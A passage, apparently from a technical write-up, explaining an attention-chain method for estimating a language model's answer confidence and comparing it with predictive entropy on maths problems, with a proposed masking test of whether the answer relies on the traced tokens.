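3. Take the largest weight that these heads give each earlier token, add up the results for all the tokens under examination, and keep at most three tokens with high totals.
4. Repeat from those tokens until no new reasoning tokens turn up.

They then keep up to ten of the tokens found, try likely alternatives for one token at a time, and add up the resulting probabilities to estimate the model's confidence in the answer.

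Without the first step, heads that attend only to the start marker would have the lowest entropy and dominate the selection. But the rescaling can make a head look sharply focused on tokens it barely attends to. If a head puts 99% of its weight on the marker, 0.8% on one token and 0.2% on another, the last two weights become 80% and 20%, with an entropy of 0.72 bits.

Li and colleagues compared this confidence score with predictive entropy, the entropy of the model's predictions over the response, across nine models with one to nine billion parameters. On difficult mathematics problems, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 25.8 percentage points for the attention-chain score and 35.3 for average entropy per token. On easier school problems, the two gaps were about equal. Total predictive entropy better separated right from wrong answers on both sets of problems, partly because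 wrong answers were longer and so accumulated more entropy.

Tracing attention made only a modest difference. On three small models, choosing tokens by their similarity to the answer instead lowered the average AUROC by 1.0 to 1.8 points, depending on the dataset. None of these tests shows whether the answer relied on the tokens in the chain. One could check this by masking those tokens, separately masking the same number of other reasoning tokens, and comparing how much each changes the prediction.
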